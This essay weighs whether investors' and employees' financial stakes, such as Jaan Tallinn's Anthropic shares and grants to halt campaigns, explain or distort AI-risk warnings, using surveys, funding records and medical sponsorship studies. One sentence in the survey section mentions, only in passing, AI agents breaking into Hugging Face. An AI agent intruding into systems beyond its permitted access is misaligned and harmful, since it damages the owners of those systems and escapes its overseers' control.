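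Others have pointed out that investors may find it socially awkward to criticise a company they have bought into, and have suggested that Tallinn publish his concerns about a company before he invests. This would qualify his approval and give recruits a list of things to watch for.

Dai's refusal looks very expensive now. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's valuation grew 87-fold in less than three years, to $350 billion in January, and it reached $965 billion in May. But the size of his sacrifice depends on what he expected when he refused. Someone who thinks an investment is fairly priced loses nothing on average by declining it. Dai took powerful AI seriously, so he probably expected more from the shares than most people did, and his refusal was a real sacrifice, though much smaller than today's valuation implies.

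The rise in Anthropic's value also changes what Tallinn's gifts show. Fortune (2020) reported that he kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency. He tied his five-year giving pledge to the price of ether, Ethereum's currency. Tallinn (2025) explains in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that he owed 20,000 times ether's lowest price of the year, or $42 million in 2024, and that his donations that year funded $51 million of grants. So for years he was probably funding AI safety with a cryptocurrency fortune while his AI shares gained value on paper.

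When he signed the pause letter in 2023, Anthropic was worth about $4 billion, and a halt would have cost him a modest sum. The size of his stake isn't public, but unless he has sold most of it, a halt could now cost him far more. Even so, his grant to PauseAI Global was the fourth-largest he made without matching conditions in the 2026 round. If his concern had depended on a halt costing him little, he would probably have lost interest by then.

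Tallinn also funds criticism of Anthropic that stops short of demanding a halt. The same round includes $1,305,000 for Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, whose forecasters later found that Anthropic's training delay would make very little difference. In 2025 he gave $251,000 to the whistleblower group AIWI, then called OAISIS. These grants fit poorly with the selection version of the interest account, which holds that funders' interests decide who gets a hearing.

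### How much of the choice is Tallinn's

Tallinn doesn't pick these grants alone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes how twelve assessors estimated the value of giving each applicant each additional dollar, while Tallinn decided how much to defer to each assessor. Software converted these judgments into grant amounts, which Tallinn could then adjust. The process favours projects that at least one assessor is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable. One enthusiastic assessor could therefore have secured a large grant for a halt campaign, even if Tallinn was lukewarm about it.

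The group of six assessors that included Soares and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, recommended only $46,000 for MIRI that year, despite the two men's apparent conflict of interest. Another group of three, which included Mowshowitz, recommended $1,561,000. Tallinn had made Mowshowitz an unconditional gift of $200,000 the previous year. There is no sign of anything improper in this, but the people who advise Tallinn, receive his money and comment on AI companies overlap a good deal.

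Most of MIRI's money was also conditional. Tallinn promised $1,392,000 of it as a matching pledge, which he would pay only to the extent that MIRI raised the same amount from other people by the end of 2025. He would therefore pay less if other donors gave less, though the match also gave them a reason to contribute.

But Tallinn made the final decision on the amounts, and nobody could have misled him about what MIRI and PauseAI want. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists his priorities for the fund, which include speed limits for AI, liability laws, certification of data centres, committees with a veto, and off-switches. Most of these would also restrict Anthropic.

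Campaigns for a complete halt are still a small part of what Tallinn funds. The three grants to PauseAI organisations come to about 2.4% of the $63.64 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute from its main 2026 round. He has separately promised at least $5 million towards a prize for security inspections that AI companies carry out on one another before releasing new models. Anthropic could keep operating under such inspections, and might even gain from them if they made customers trust it more.

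### Whether a gift to a halt campaign is a hedge

A financial hedge pays its owner when another of the owner's holdings falls. A gift to a halt campaign doesn't do this, although people who are suspicious of Tallinn sometimes say that he is hedging his bets.

Suppose an investor owns $1 billion of shares in an AI company, and a halt would remove 80% of their value. He gives $1 million to a campaign and thereby raises the chance of a halt by 0.1 percentage points. This adds an expected loss of

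0.001 × 0.8 × $1 billion = $800,000.

The gift therefore costs him $1.8 million in all, whereas a donor with no shares would be only $1 million poorer.

He could have hedged by spending the $1 million on put options, which would let him sell shares at a fixed price even after the market price had collapsed. If the options paid $200 million after a halt, he would have $400 million left instead of $200 million. The campaign pays him nothing whether or not it succeeds, and it makes the collapse more likely.

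The $800,000 depends on guesses about how much the gift raises the chance of a halt and how far the shares would then fall, and a critic can dispute both. If the investor thinks that the campaign is almost hopeless and that his gift raises the chance of a halt by only one in 100,000, his expected loss on the shares is $8,000. He might then fund the campaign for appearances and hardly notice the cost. If the halt let companies keep selling their existing models and save the expense of training new ones, as some of the slowdowns they have proposed would, the shares might fall by only 20%, which would reduce the $800,000 to $200,000, or they might not fall at all.

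Protests outside the company's offices calling for it to close seem unlikely to raise its share price enough to repay the funder, even if alarm about AI also advertises it. For the $1 million gift to pay for itself, the protesters would have to add 0.18% to the company's value, which is about $1.7 billion for a company worth $965 billion.

The word "hedge" fits better for plans and reputations. Tallinn may hope that a careful company can build powerful AI safely, and want a halt as a fallback in case it can't. Only someone who cares how AI turns out would need such a fallback, so accepting this explanation means accepting most of what his defenders want to show.

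A less flattering explanation would be that Tallinn is protecting his reputation. If AI caused a disaster, he could say that he had funded the opposition, and if it went well, he would be known as an early backer of Anthropic. For a very rich man, $1 million is a small amount to spend on that protection. It would be an odd way to win admiration today, though, since people who want a halt criticise his investments and people who build AI have little reason to thank him for funding protests. His gifts are also much larger, and began much earlier, than protecting his reputation would require.

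### Mission hedging

The economist Brigitte Roth Tran gave Tallinn's third reason a formal basis in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017). She asked how a charitable foundation should invest when some companies worsen the problem it fights. If a company earns more as the harm grows, and the foundation's grants also do more good then, the company's shares provide extra money when it is most useful. Roth Tran calls investing on this basis mission hedging, and shows that it can justify holding more of the company's shares than an ordinary investor would.

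Suppose a foundation with $100 million thinks that fast and slow progress in AI are equally likely. Ordinary shares would leave it with $100 million either way. AI shares would leave it with $180 million if progress is fast and $20 million if it is slow, so the average is the same. Now suppose that a dollar does three times as much good if progress is fast. If $1 million does one unit of good when progress is slow, ordinary shares produce an average of

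½ × (100 × 3) + ½ × (100 × 1) = 200 units,

and AI shares produce

½ × (180 × 3) + ½ × (20 × 1) = 280 units.

The foundation does 40% more good by owning the companies it is worried about.

The result reverses if money is less useful when progress is fast. If a dollar did half as much good when progress is fast as when it is slow, ordinary shares would produce 75 units and AI shares 55. Money could easily be less useful in that case. A very fast advance might leave no time to spend it, and Anthropic's success would also enrich hundreds of other people who want to donate to AI safety, at the same time as it enriched Tallinn.

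That objection is weaker for halt campaigns. Anthropic's employees will probably give little to groups that want to shut down their employer, so a shareholder willing to fund those groups may remain unusual however much money is available for safety research. Mission hedging therefore fits Tallinn's gifts to PauseAI better than his gifts to researchers.

It is also a reply to the charge that he contradicts himself by owning Anthropic shares while paying people to stop the company. If they succeed, his shares collapse, but he needs the money less because the danger has receded. If they fail, he has more money to spend on other things that might help.

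But the argument assumes that buying the shares doesn't make the harm worse. Tallinn bought new shares from Anthropic when it was a young company, so it received his money, whereas someone who buys a few shares on the stock market today gives the company nothing directly. If Tallinn's investment brought forward dangerous systems by even a little, the damage could outweigh the benefit of his later gifts. He again answers that someone else would have paid, so his defence depends heavily on that claim.

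A person who only wanted to get rich could describe his investments in the same way. Unlike such a person, Tallinn has already given away a great deal, much of it before his AI shares could have paid for it. For most of the time he has owned Anthropic shares, the company was private and its shares were hard to sell, so he has had little opportunity to show what he will do with the proceeds.

### Holly Elmore's charge against Open Philanthropy

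A list of grants leaves out the groups that asked for money and didn't get it. If shareholders' interests shape the debate about AI, they may do so mainly through these refusals.

Elmore makes this accusation against Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. She says that in 2023 it declined to explore a pause, either as a policy or as a subject for advocacy, and gave her reasons that she considers nonsensical. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that she has publicly said Coefficient Giving doesn't fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic’s interests". The article also discloses that Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, an online publication about AI policy.

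Coefficient Giving has several ties to Anthropic. Most of the money it distributes comes from Moskovitz, an early investor in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at the company, as does Carlsmith. Many people at both organizations belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence team combined.

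But the refusal on its own is very weak evidence that the funder serves Anthropic. Suppose a funder that judged groups only on merit would turn down 85 of every 100 groups like PauseAI US, because it thought them too small, too new or unlikely to succeed, and a funder that served Anthropic would turn down all 100. A refusal would then be only about 1.2 times (100/85) as likely from the funder that served Anthropic.

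Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have published its reasons for this decision, and Elmore doesn't repeat the ones she heard. It says more generally that it can't judge everything well. In an October 2025 post, *AI safety and security need more funders*, it conceded that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and urged other donors to correct its blind spots. It was inviting them to fund groups it has turned down, though this is also a convenient position for a powerful funder.

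A funder might have ordinary reasons to doubt a group like PauseAI US. It might think that protests change few minds, that governments won't agree to a pause, that researchers achieve more inside AI companies, or that a catastrophe is less likely than Elmore believes. Her style also puts some people off, and she has told effective altruists that they are protecting a conclusion they have already reached.

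Still, a careful outsider could want to support PauseAI US. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* names it as one of five top candidates for a donation, along with MIRI. An Open Philanthropy employee commented that the funder had recently recommended a grant to another of the five, Palisade Research, so the two donors' preferences partly overlapped.

Some of the ordinary reasons are also harder to separate from Anthropic's interests than they appear. A funder may avoid groups that attack AI companies because it wants to stay on good terms with those companies, believing that access lets safety researchers do more good. Even if the funder had no wish to protect anyone's shares, Anthropic would benefit from this just as much as if Elmore were right about the motive.

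The best evidence against her charge is Moskovitz's $480,000 for PauseAI Global. A donor protecting his Anthropic shares would be unlikely to help pay for a campaign to halt Anthropic's work. But the money went to the international organisation instead of Elmore's, the fund's assessors recommended it, and it came after she had made her accusation in public. It was also small for the round, in which Moskovitz was to give more than $3 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs LessWrong. The gift makes a deliberate policy of denying money to halt campaigns less likely, but it doesn't explain why Open Philanthropy said no in 2023.

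Elmore's position is some evidence against a different suspicion, that people campaign for a halt to win admiration. She spent about ten years as an organiser and researcher in effective altruism, and says she had to leave her job and eventually lost a community she loved because she worked for a pause. She has found a new community in PauseAI, whose members doubtless admire her for this work, but she can hardly have been sure in 2023 that it would exist.

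### Where Anthropic employees' money may go

Anthropic's founders and staff may soon have far more to give than Tallinn. All seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Transformer put the pledges at $37.8 billion in total when Anthropic was worth $380 billion, using Forbes's estimate that each co-founder owned about 1.8% of the company. That was nearly ten times everything Coefficient Giving had ever given away. At May's valuation of $965 billion, the same stakes would make the pledges worth about $97 billion.

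Much of this money may never reach AI safety. The pledges aren't legally binding, very rich people often take years to start giving on a large scale, and donors in effective altruism also support other causes, such as malaria bed nets. Some of the money will go into politics. By March 2026, Anthropic itself had given $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safety regulation, and its employees had given $401,250 to four such candidates' campaigns.

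Transformer expects that PauseAI and MIRI will receive little funding. The money is more likely to go to groups that test AI systems, do alignment research or draft rules that companies can accept. Groups that want hardly any regulation will probably receive little too. Karnofsky has argued for work that gets companies to do more "risk-reducing things that don’t slow them down", and a commenter quoted by Transformer predicted that donors from the industry would be reluctant to act against the source of their money.

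These predictions don't require anyone to be cynical. Anthropic employees would probably favour research over protest even if they owned no shares, because most people who thought that the company should stop would not have joined it. But the effect on the public debate could be large. Suppose halt campaigns now receive 10% of the $100 million that donors spend on AI safety ($10 million). If Anthropic employees added $900 million and gave 1% of it ($9 million) to halt campaigns, the campaigns' funding would nearly double to $19 million, but their share of the total would fall to 1.9%.

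This kind of selection would work against the most alarming message. On the interest account, funders who profit from alarm should reward whoever is most frightening. Anthropic's employees seem more likely to reward people who say that AI is dangerous but that companies like theirs can manage the danger if they are careful enough. If their donations distort the debate, they may make the public too confident in Anthropic, as well as too impressed by its technology.

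### Rules on accepting money from AI companies

The groups most likely to receive this money include some whose job is to check Anthropic's work. In February 2026 the company updated its safety policy to recommend that developers have independent bodies review their safety claims, and required that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky has acknowledged the difficulty that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the same non-profits. A reviewer that depends on those donations would be worse off if Anthropic's shares fell, even though it owns none.

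METR, the evaluation group that Benton joined, told Transformer that it doesn't accept money from AI companies, their executives, or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". It said its practice is usually stricter, and that it has turned down donations to stay impartial and be seen as impartial. Refusing money is some evidence that METR values its impartiality, but METR also has a practical reason to refuse, because an evaluator that nobody trusted would soon have no work.

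METR's stated rule doesn't cover investors. In the 2026 round, Tallinn was to give METR $775,000 outright and up to $1,426,000 more in matching funds. His shares give him a reason to want favorable reports about Anthropic, but the rest of his giving suggests he would welcome critical ones. It is hard to predict which way his money might bias METR, if at all.

Other groups are less strict. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. When the publication Transformer asked in early 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from those companies' employees. This may not matter much for MIRI, because few of those employees are likely to offer it money. If some did, MIRI would have to decide whether to accept money from people who work in the industry it wants to halt. The money would help its campaign, and a gift from someone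 who understood MIRI's aims would be better evidence of that donor's beliefs than a gift to a group that would let AI companies continue their work.

Journalists who cover these disputes have the same problem. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, refuses corporate money from developers of the most capable AI systems and, for now, personal donations from their employees. But it can take money from investors in those companies, and Tallinn was to give it $807,000 in the 2026 round. Transformer depends on money from two early investors in Anthropic, Tallinn and Moskovitz. It still printed Elmore's accusation against its main funder and warned that Anthropic's money could lead to groupthink, so their money has not kept it silent on the subject. It is impossible to tell from one article whether it would have been harsher with other funders.

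## How far these cases should change a reader's mind

Defenders of AI warnings tend to cite Kokotajlo, who risked most of his family's wealth, or Tallinn, who pays for a campaign to halt a company he invested in. Critics tend to cite executives who warned of catastrophe shortly before selling shares. One clear case of someone warning against their own interest refutes the claim that self-interest explains every warning, but it is much weaker evidence about whether self-interest raises the general level of alarm or determines whose warnings are heard. Those questions depend on how often people behave like Kokotajlo, and hardly anyone on either side offers a figure.

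### One warning among thousands

Some invented numbers show the problem. Imagine that AI companies have 5,000 employees who know enough to judge the danger. If interest governs what they say, 0.1% of them will still warn the public against their employer's wishes. If it doesn't, 1% will. We would expect 5 warnings if interest governs speech and 50 if it does not, which is a large difference. But the chance of hearing at least one warning is

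1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

if interest governs speech, and so close to 100% if it does not that the gap hardly matters. The likelihood ratio is about 1.007. Someone who knows only that an employee has spoken out has learned almost nothing about which hypothesis is true.

The number of warnings is much more informative. With these rates, 19 or fewer warnings favour the hypothesis that interest governs speech, and any more favour the alternative. The evidence becomes overwhelming within a few warnings of that threshold, since a count of exactly 17 is nearly 400 times as likely if interest governs speech, and a count of 22 is about 270 times as likely if it does not. Real evidence would be far less decisive, because nobody knows the two rates in advance and employees influence one another.

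The result of such a count would depend on what qualifies as a warning. If a signature on a mass letter is enough, *Pacing the Frontier* alone provides 1,386. Counting only people who resigned and put a known sum of money at risk leaves a handful of cases, and Kokotajlo's may be the only one with a published estimate of the sum. Someone who chose the definition after seeing the totals could make the count support either side.

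The count should also be compared with the number of people who had relevant knowledge, were free to speak and stood to lose something by speaking, whether or not they spoke. Even then, the result depends on how many of them privately think the danger is grave. If ten of 5,000 employees have given warnings and only 20 are privately alarmed, half of the alarmed employees have spoken. If 2,000 are alarmed, only one in 200 has. An anonymous survey could distinguish these cases, but a list of resignations can't.

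A fair count would also include employees of AI safety organisations who conclude that the danger is small and say so. Their jobs depend on donors who are worried about AI, so they would be speaking against their funders' interest. Nobody seems to keep a list of such people. If they are very rare, perhaps the evidence for danger is strong, or perhaps others who agree with them also keep quiet because of money and friendship.

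### Witnesses who know each other

Several people who reach the same conclusion independently provide much stronger evidence than one person does. If the testimony of each of five independent witnesses has a likelihood ratio of 3, the combined ratio is 3⁵, or 243. But if all five were convinced by the same essay for the same reason, the combined ratio stays close to 3.

The people who warn about AI against their own interests are partly independent of one another. Benton, Hubinger and Coxon all worked at Anthropic, Tallinn consulted Yudkowsky and Soares, and many of these people learned the same arguments from the same forum.

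Language models provide an extreme example of opinions that aren't independent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to a survey question about extinction. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas human researchers had given answers from 0% to 100%. The developers train their models on much of the same text, including reports of earlier surveys, so the models' agreement may reflect only that shared text and shouldn't be counted as agreement among 241 independent sources.

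*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts who knew least about the main ideas in AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. We would expect this if the ideas are correct and persuade people who study them, but also if worried people seek the ideas out, or if people come to believe them by spending time with others who do.

When people get their views from the same sources, their agreement is weaker evidence that the danger is real, but the evidence that they are sincere weakens less. Kokotajlo and Coxon may have picked up their views from overlapping circles, but each decided separately what to give up, so each decision is evidence of that person's sincerity. Shared influences also weaken the evidence from sceptics' agreement, so thirty members of a university department who all find talk of extinction silly don't provide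 thirty independent reasons for thinking so.

### The people who leave quietly

Researchers who resign because AI might kill everyone make the news, but those who resign to move closer to family do not. Coxon became famous within days, but nobody seems to have become famous for leaving an AI company and saying that the risks were under control.

Suppose 300 researchers leave AI companies in a year. Five leave because they are alarmed, ten because they are tired of colleagues who talk about doom, and 285 for ordinary reasons. If journalists report on four of the alarmed researchers and one of the ten sceptics, newspaper readers will hear about five departures, 80% of them caused by alarm. The true figure is under 2%, and it is only a third even among the 15 who left because of the argument over danger. This can happen even if every article is accurate and the journalists chose their stories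 sensibly.

People also select themselves into these cases. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a median risk estimate of about 50% before the event began. AI researchers asked a very similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The wording and dates differed a little, but the authors think the gap probably reflects in part who chose to attend. If choosing to spend an evening on the subject can be associated with a tenfold difference in estimates, choosing to resign over it might be associated with a larger one.

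A broader sample gives a different impression of what worries the field. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers what worried them most about AI. Only about 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation. The same team's article for Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, contrasts this with years of alarming headlines.

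The 3% figure is good evidence that the researchers in the headlines were not typical in 2024, but it doesn't show that the others thought catastrophe impossible. The survey asked about people's greatest worry, so someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending civilisation but is certain it will spread lies might well answer "misinformation". Another 4% named alignment and control, which is closely related to existential risk. The survey also closed in July 2024, long before AI agents broke into Hugging Face or did much of the research at leading companies.

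### Sincere and mistaken, sincere and right

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. Google dismissed him the following month. He had risked his job to speak, and there is little reason to doubt that he meant what he said, but most researchers rejected the claim.

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle. Months before *Challenger*'s launch in January 1986, he warned that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints could fail. He and his colleagues later argued against launching in the cold, but their managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after take-off, killing all seven people on board, and a presidential commission found that an O-ring seal had failed. Boisjoly testified to the commission, and by his account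 his colleagues and managers then shunned him.

Most of Boisjoly's sacrifices came after the disaster had confirmed his warning, and they did not make him right. The important difference between him and Lemoine is their evidence. Boisjoly had data from earlier flights, he could name the part that would fail and the conditions in which it would fail, and other engineers could check his reasoning. Allan McDonald, who directed the booster project at the company, refused to sign the launch approval. Lemoine had long conversations with a program that had learned to imitate human conversation. Such a program could easily talk about having feelings whether or not it had any, so the conversations could not settle the question.

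A sacrifice can show that a person believes a danger is real, but the strength of that belief as evidence depends on how well people in that position can tell whether it is. Suppose 30% of well-informed researchers would become convinced of a grave danger if it existed, and 20% would become convinced even if it didn't, because the arguments are persuasive and their colleagues are worried. Even perfect proof that one researcher is convinced would then multiply the odds of danger by only 1.5 (30/20). A reader who had put the danger at 10% should move to about 14%, and no further sacrifice by that researcher could justify a higher estimate.

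Suppose an engineer has test data good enough that he would become convinced a seal was unsafe 80% of the time when it was and 5% of the time when it wasn't. He is 16 times as likely to be convinced if the seal is unsafe, so proof that he is convinced should move the same reader from 10% to 64%. His belief is much stronger evidence than the other speaker's, though both are equally sincere.

Some AI warnings are easier to check than others. Leike's colleagues could have contradicted his complaint that his team lacked computing power, whereas Coxon's forecast of a catastrophe relies much more on judgement. The cases of Lemoine and Boisjoly don't show how often such judgements are right, because two examples are too few to establish a rate.

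### What researchers say when somebody asks them all

Surveys avoid some of these problems because they also reach people who would never write an open letter. If alarm about AI benefits AI companies, and this affects what their staff believe, people in industry should give higher estimates of the danger than people at universities.

The most recent and smallest comparison is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so previously, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that automation would lead to explosive growth.

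This fits the interest account, since explosive growth would make an AI company extremely valuable. But company researchers also see unreleased models, and people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join these companies. The sample can't distinguish between these explanations. The interviewers invited 182 people and interviewed 25. They found ten of the 25 through other participants or through professional contacts made at a training programme for AI safety researchers, so this study also has the problem of witnesses who know one another.

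O'Donovan and colleagues' survey is much larger. In June 2024 they invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 replies, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations. Researchers at firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%), and slightly more likely to name jobs (9% against 7%). O'Donovan and colleagues do not report a difference on existential risk.

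These answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that industry staff have come to believe alarming claims because those claims are profitable. They fit better with an ordinary interest in calming the public, or with staff knowing more about what the systems can't do. However, "firms" here includes every kind of company that publishes AI research, so people at Anthropic or OpenAI could hold quite different views without changing the total much.

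The survey that asked most directly about extinction is older still. In October 2023 Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. They put slightly different questions to randomly chosen groups:

| What the question asked about | Number of answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
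| AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same result, caused by humans being unable to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI causing the same result within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The researchers gave a higher figure for extinction caused by losing control of AI than for extinction caused by AI in any way, even though losing control is only one of those ways and so can't be more probable than all of them together. Mentioning a cause apparently made the disaster easier to imagine. In other research that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates gave answers nearly a million times apart depending on whether the question included examples of very unlikely events. The 5% is therefore a poor estimate of the danger, but it is more useful for comparing groups that answered the same question.

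Researchers in industry and academia both gave a median probability of 5% to extinction. When asked about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, those in industry were a little more hopeful, giving a median of 12.75% to extremely good outcomes, compared with 10% in academia. Both groups gave a median of 5% to extremely bad outcomes.

Having thought about the subject made more difference than the employer did. Those who had thought a lot about it gave a median of 9% for extinction, against 5% for those who had thought little, though worried people may simply think about it more. (The paper also gives a much larger gap between these groups on a related question, but that gap contradicts the medians in its next table.)

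Equal medians are fairly good evidence against the idea that working in the AI industry makes people more alarmed. They are weaker evidence about the companies at the centre of the dispute. A median doesn't show how extreme the highest answers are, and people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so one group could contain many more very worried people than the other and still have a median of 5%. Most of the industry researchers probably worked for firms that had never advertised their products as dangerous. And since nobody earns money from an anonymous answer, interest could lead people to exaggerate in public without changing what they tell a survey.

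The results also depend on who took part, and only 15% of the people invited did. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) compared random samples of people who had and hadn't replied, and found that industry researchers were only 61% as common among those who had as among those who hadn't. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that asking for a probability of extinction in itself promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, answers a different complaint in its *FAQ*, that only a handful of people faced such questions. The two types of question that mention extinction covered 97% and 95% of respondents, but those figures can't show what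 people like Dietterich would have said.

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey, and the main donors behind both also had a stake in the subject, having invested early in Anthropic. The acknowledgements thank Tallinn, Carlsmith and Kokotajlo for their help. But the researchers registered their analysis in advance, which limited their freedom to pick striking results, and the survey didn't show that the industry was especially alarmed, even if a funder wanted it to.

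All of these answers are old for such a fast-moving subject. In July 2025, Grace wrote in a reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that results from a 2024 edition should be out soon, but they don't seem to have appeared.

### How medicine measured a funding effect

Medical researchers had a similar dispute over drug company funding. Critics said that companies bought favourable results, and researchers who took their money replied, often truthfully, that nobody had told them what to find. The dispute became much clearer once people compared large numbers of trials instead of examining individual researchers.

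The best-known comparison of industry-funded trials with other trials is by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. They combined studies that had each compared trial outcomes by funding source. In the 2012 version, industry-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely as others to report a positive outcome (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44), according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* adds that industry-funded studies were also less likely to find harms. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that the 2017 update drew on 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials and reached much the same results.

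If 60 of every 100 independently funded trials favour the drug, a ratio of 1.32 means that about 79 of every 100 industry-funded trials do. If the trials are otherwise alike, 60 of those 79 would have been favourable whoever paid, and the remaining 21 of the 100 were unfavourable despite the sponsor. The finding would therefore stand even if someone pointed to a hundred honest sponsored researchers, and it would not show that any particular sponsored trial was wrong.

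Much of the effect of funding does not require dishonesty. The Cochrane reviewers found that, by the usual measures of quality, industry-funded trials were about as well protected against bias as other trials. One possible explanation for the effect is that researchers drew conclusions their data did not justify, and another is the choice of what to test. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials, which found that most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. A researcher can run such a trial carefully and never discover that a competitor's drug works better. The same article describes research projects sponsored by the food industry, 40% of which looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and only 10% at highly processed food.

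The effect of funding on results varies by field. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable result were four to eight times higher if the manufacturer had paid. Of the 35 studies that tested the drinks' effects directly, none of the 16 funded entirely by industry was unfavourable, compared with 7 of the other 19. If funding made no difference, the chance of all seven falling among those 19 would be less than 1%. In surgery, by contrast, only five of eleven studies found a significant association between sponsorship and positive results. Someone who looked at only one branch of medicine could therefore have concluded either that funding is linked to results or that it isn't.

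### What a similar study of AI warnings would compare

Researchers could use most of this design to study AI warnings. They would collect a large sample of papers, public statements and forecasts instead of trials, chosen by a fixed rule and not by how much attention they received. They would then compare people of similar expertise who differ in who pays them and whether they own shares.

The researchers would first have to say which result each funder wants. This is obvious for a drug company but not for an AI company, which might gain if people are alarmed about AI in general but calm about its own products. The researchers should therefore measure concern about AI separately from concern about the company's products. If Anthropic's staff turn out to be more worried than equally informed outsiders about both AI and Claude, or less worried about both, the explanation based on interest needs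 changing.

*Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, a study of reviews of artificially sweetened drinks, compared each review's results with its conclusions to see whether sponsored authors were drawing favourable conclusions from unfavourable data. Someone could do the same with AI safety reports by asking readers who don't know the author's employer whether the summary is more alarming, or more soothing, than the experiments justify. The study also repeated its analysis without the reviews that disclosed no funding, because industry might have paid for some of them. This step would be essential for AI, because researchers who warn about AI rarely say how many shares they own, whereas most reports of clinical trials declare who paid.

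The hardest problem is that people who are already worried may choose certain employers. Following the same people over time would help, because their later opinions could be compared with their earlier ones. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, collect monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and elsewhere. If enough of them change jobs, researchers could see whether their forecasts also change, and whether that happens before or after the move. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts from companies, universities, governments and civil society in three rounds. Experts in this kind of study normally see a summary of the group's answers between rounds, so a comparison by employer should use the first round, before they have influenced one another.

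Such a study would need a large sample. Suppose that 30% of independent researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, and that an AI company's money raises that share to about 40%, the same ratio as in medicine. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the study would need between 350 and 400 people in each group. A few dozen interviews or a list of famous resignations could easily miss it.

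Even a clear difference between the groups would not show which of them was right. Independent academics may be too calm, and safety organisations that take no company money still have donors with opinions. Comparing forecasts with what later happens offers a way around this. If company researchers regularly predict that AI will reach dangerous abilities sooner than it does, and independent researchers with the same information don't, that would be evidence of inflation. If independent researchers are regularly surprised by how soon it does, the companies' warnings deserve more trust than their motives suggest.
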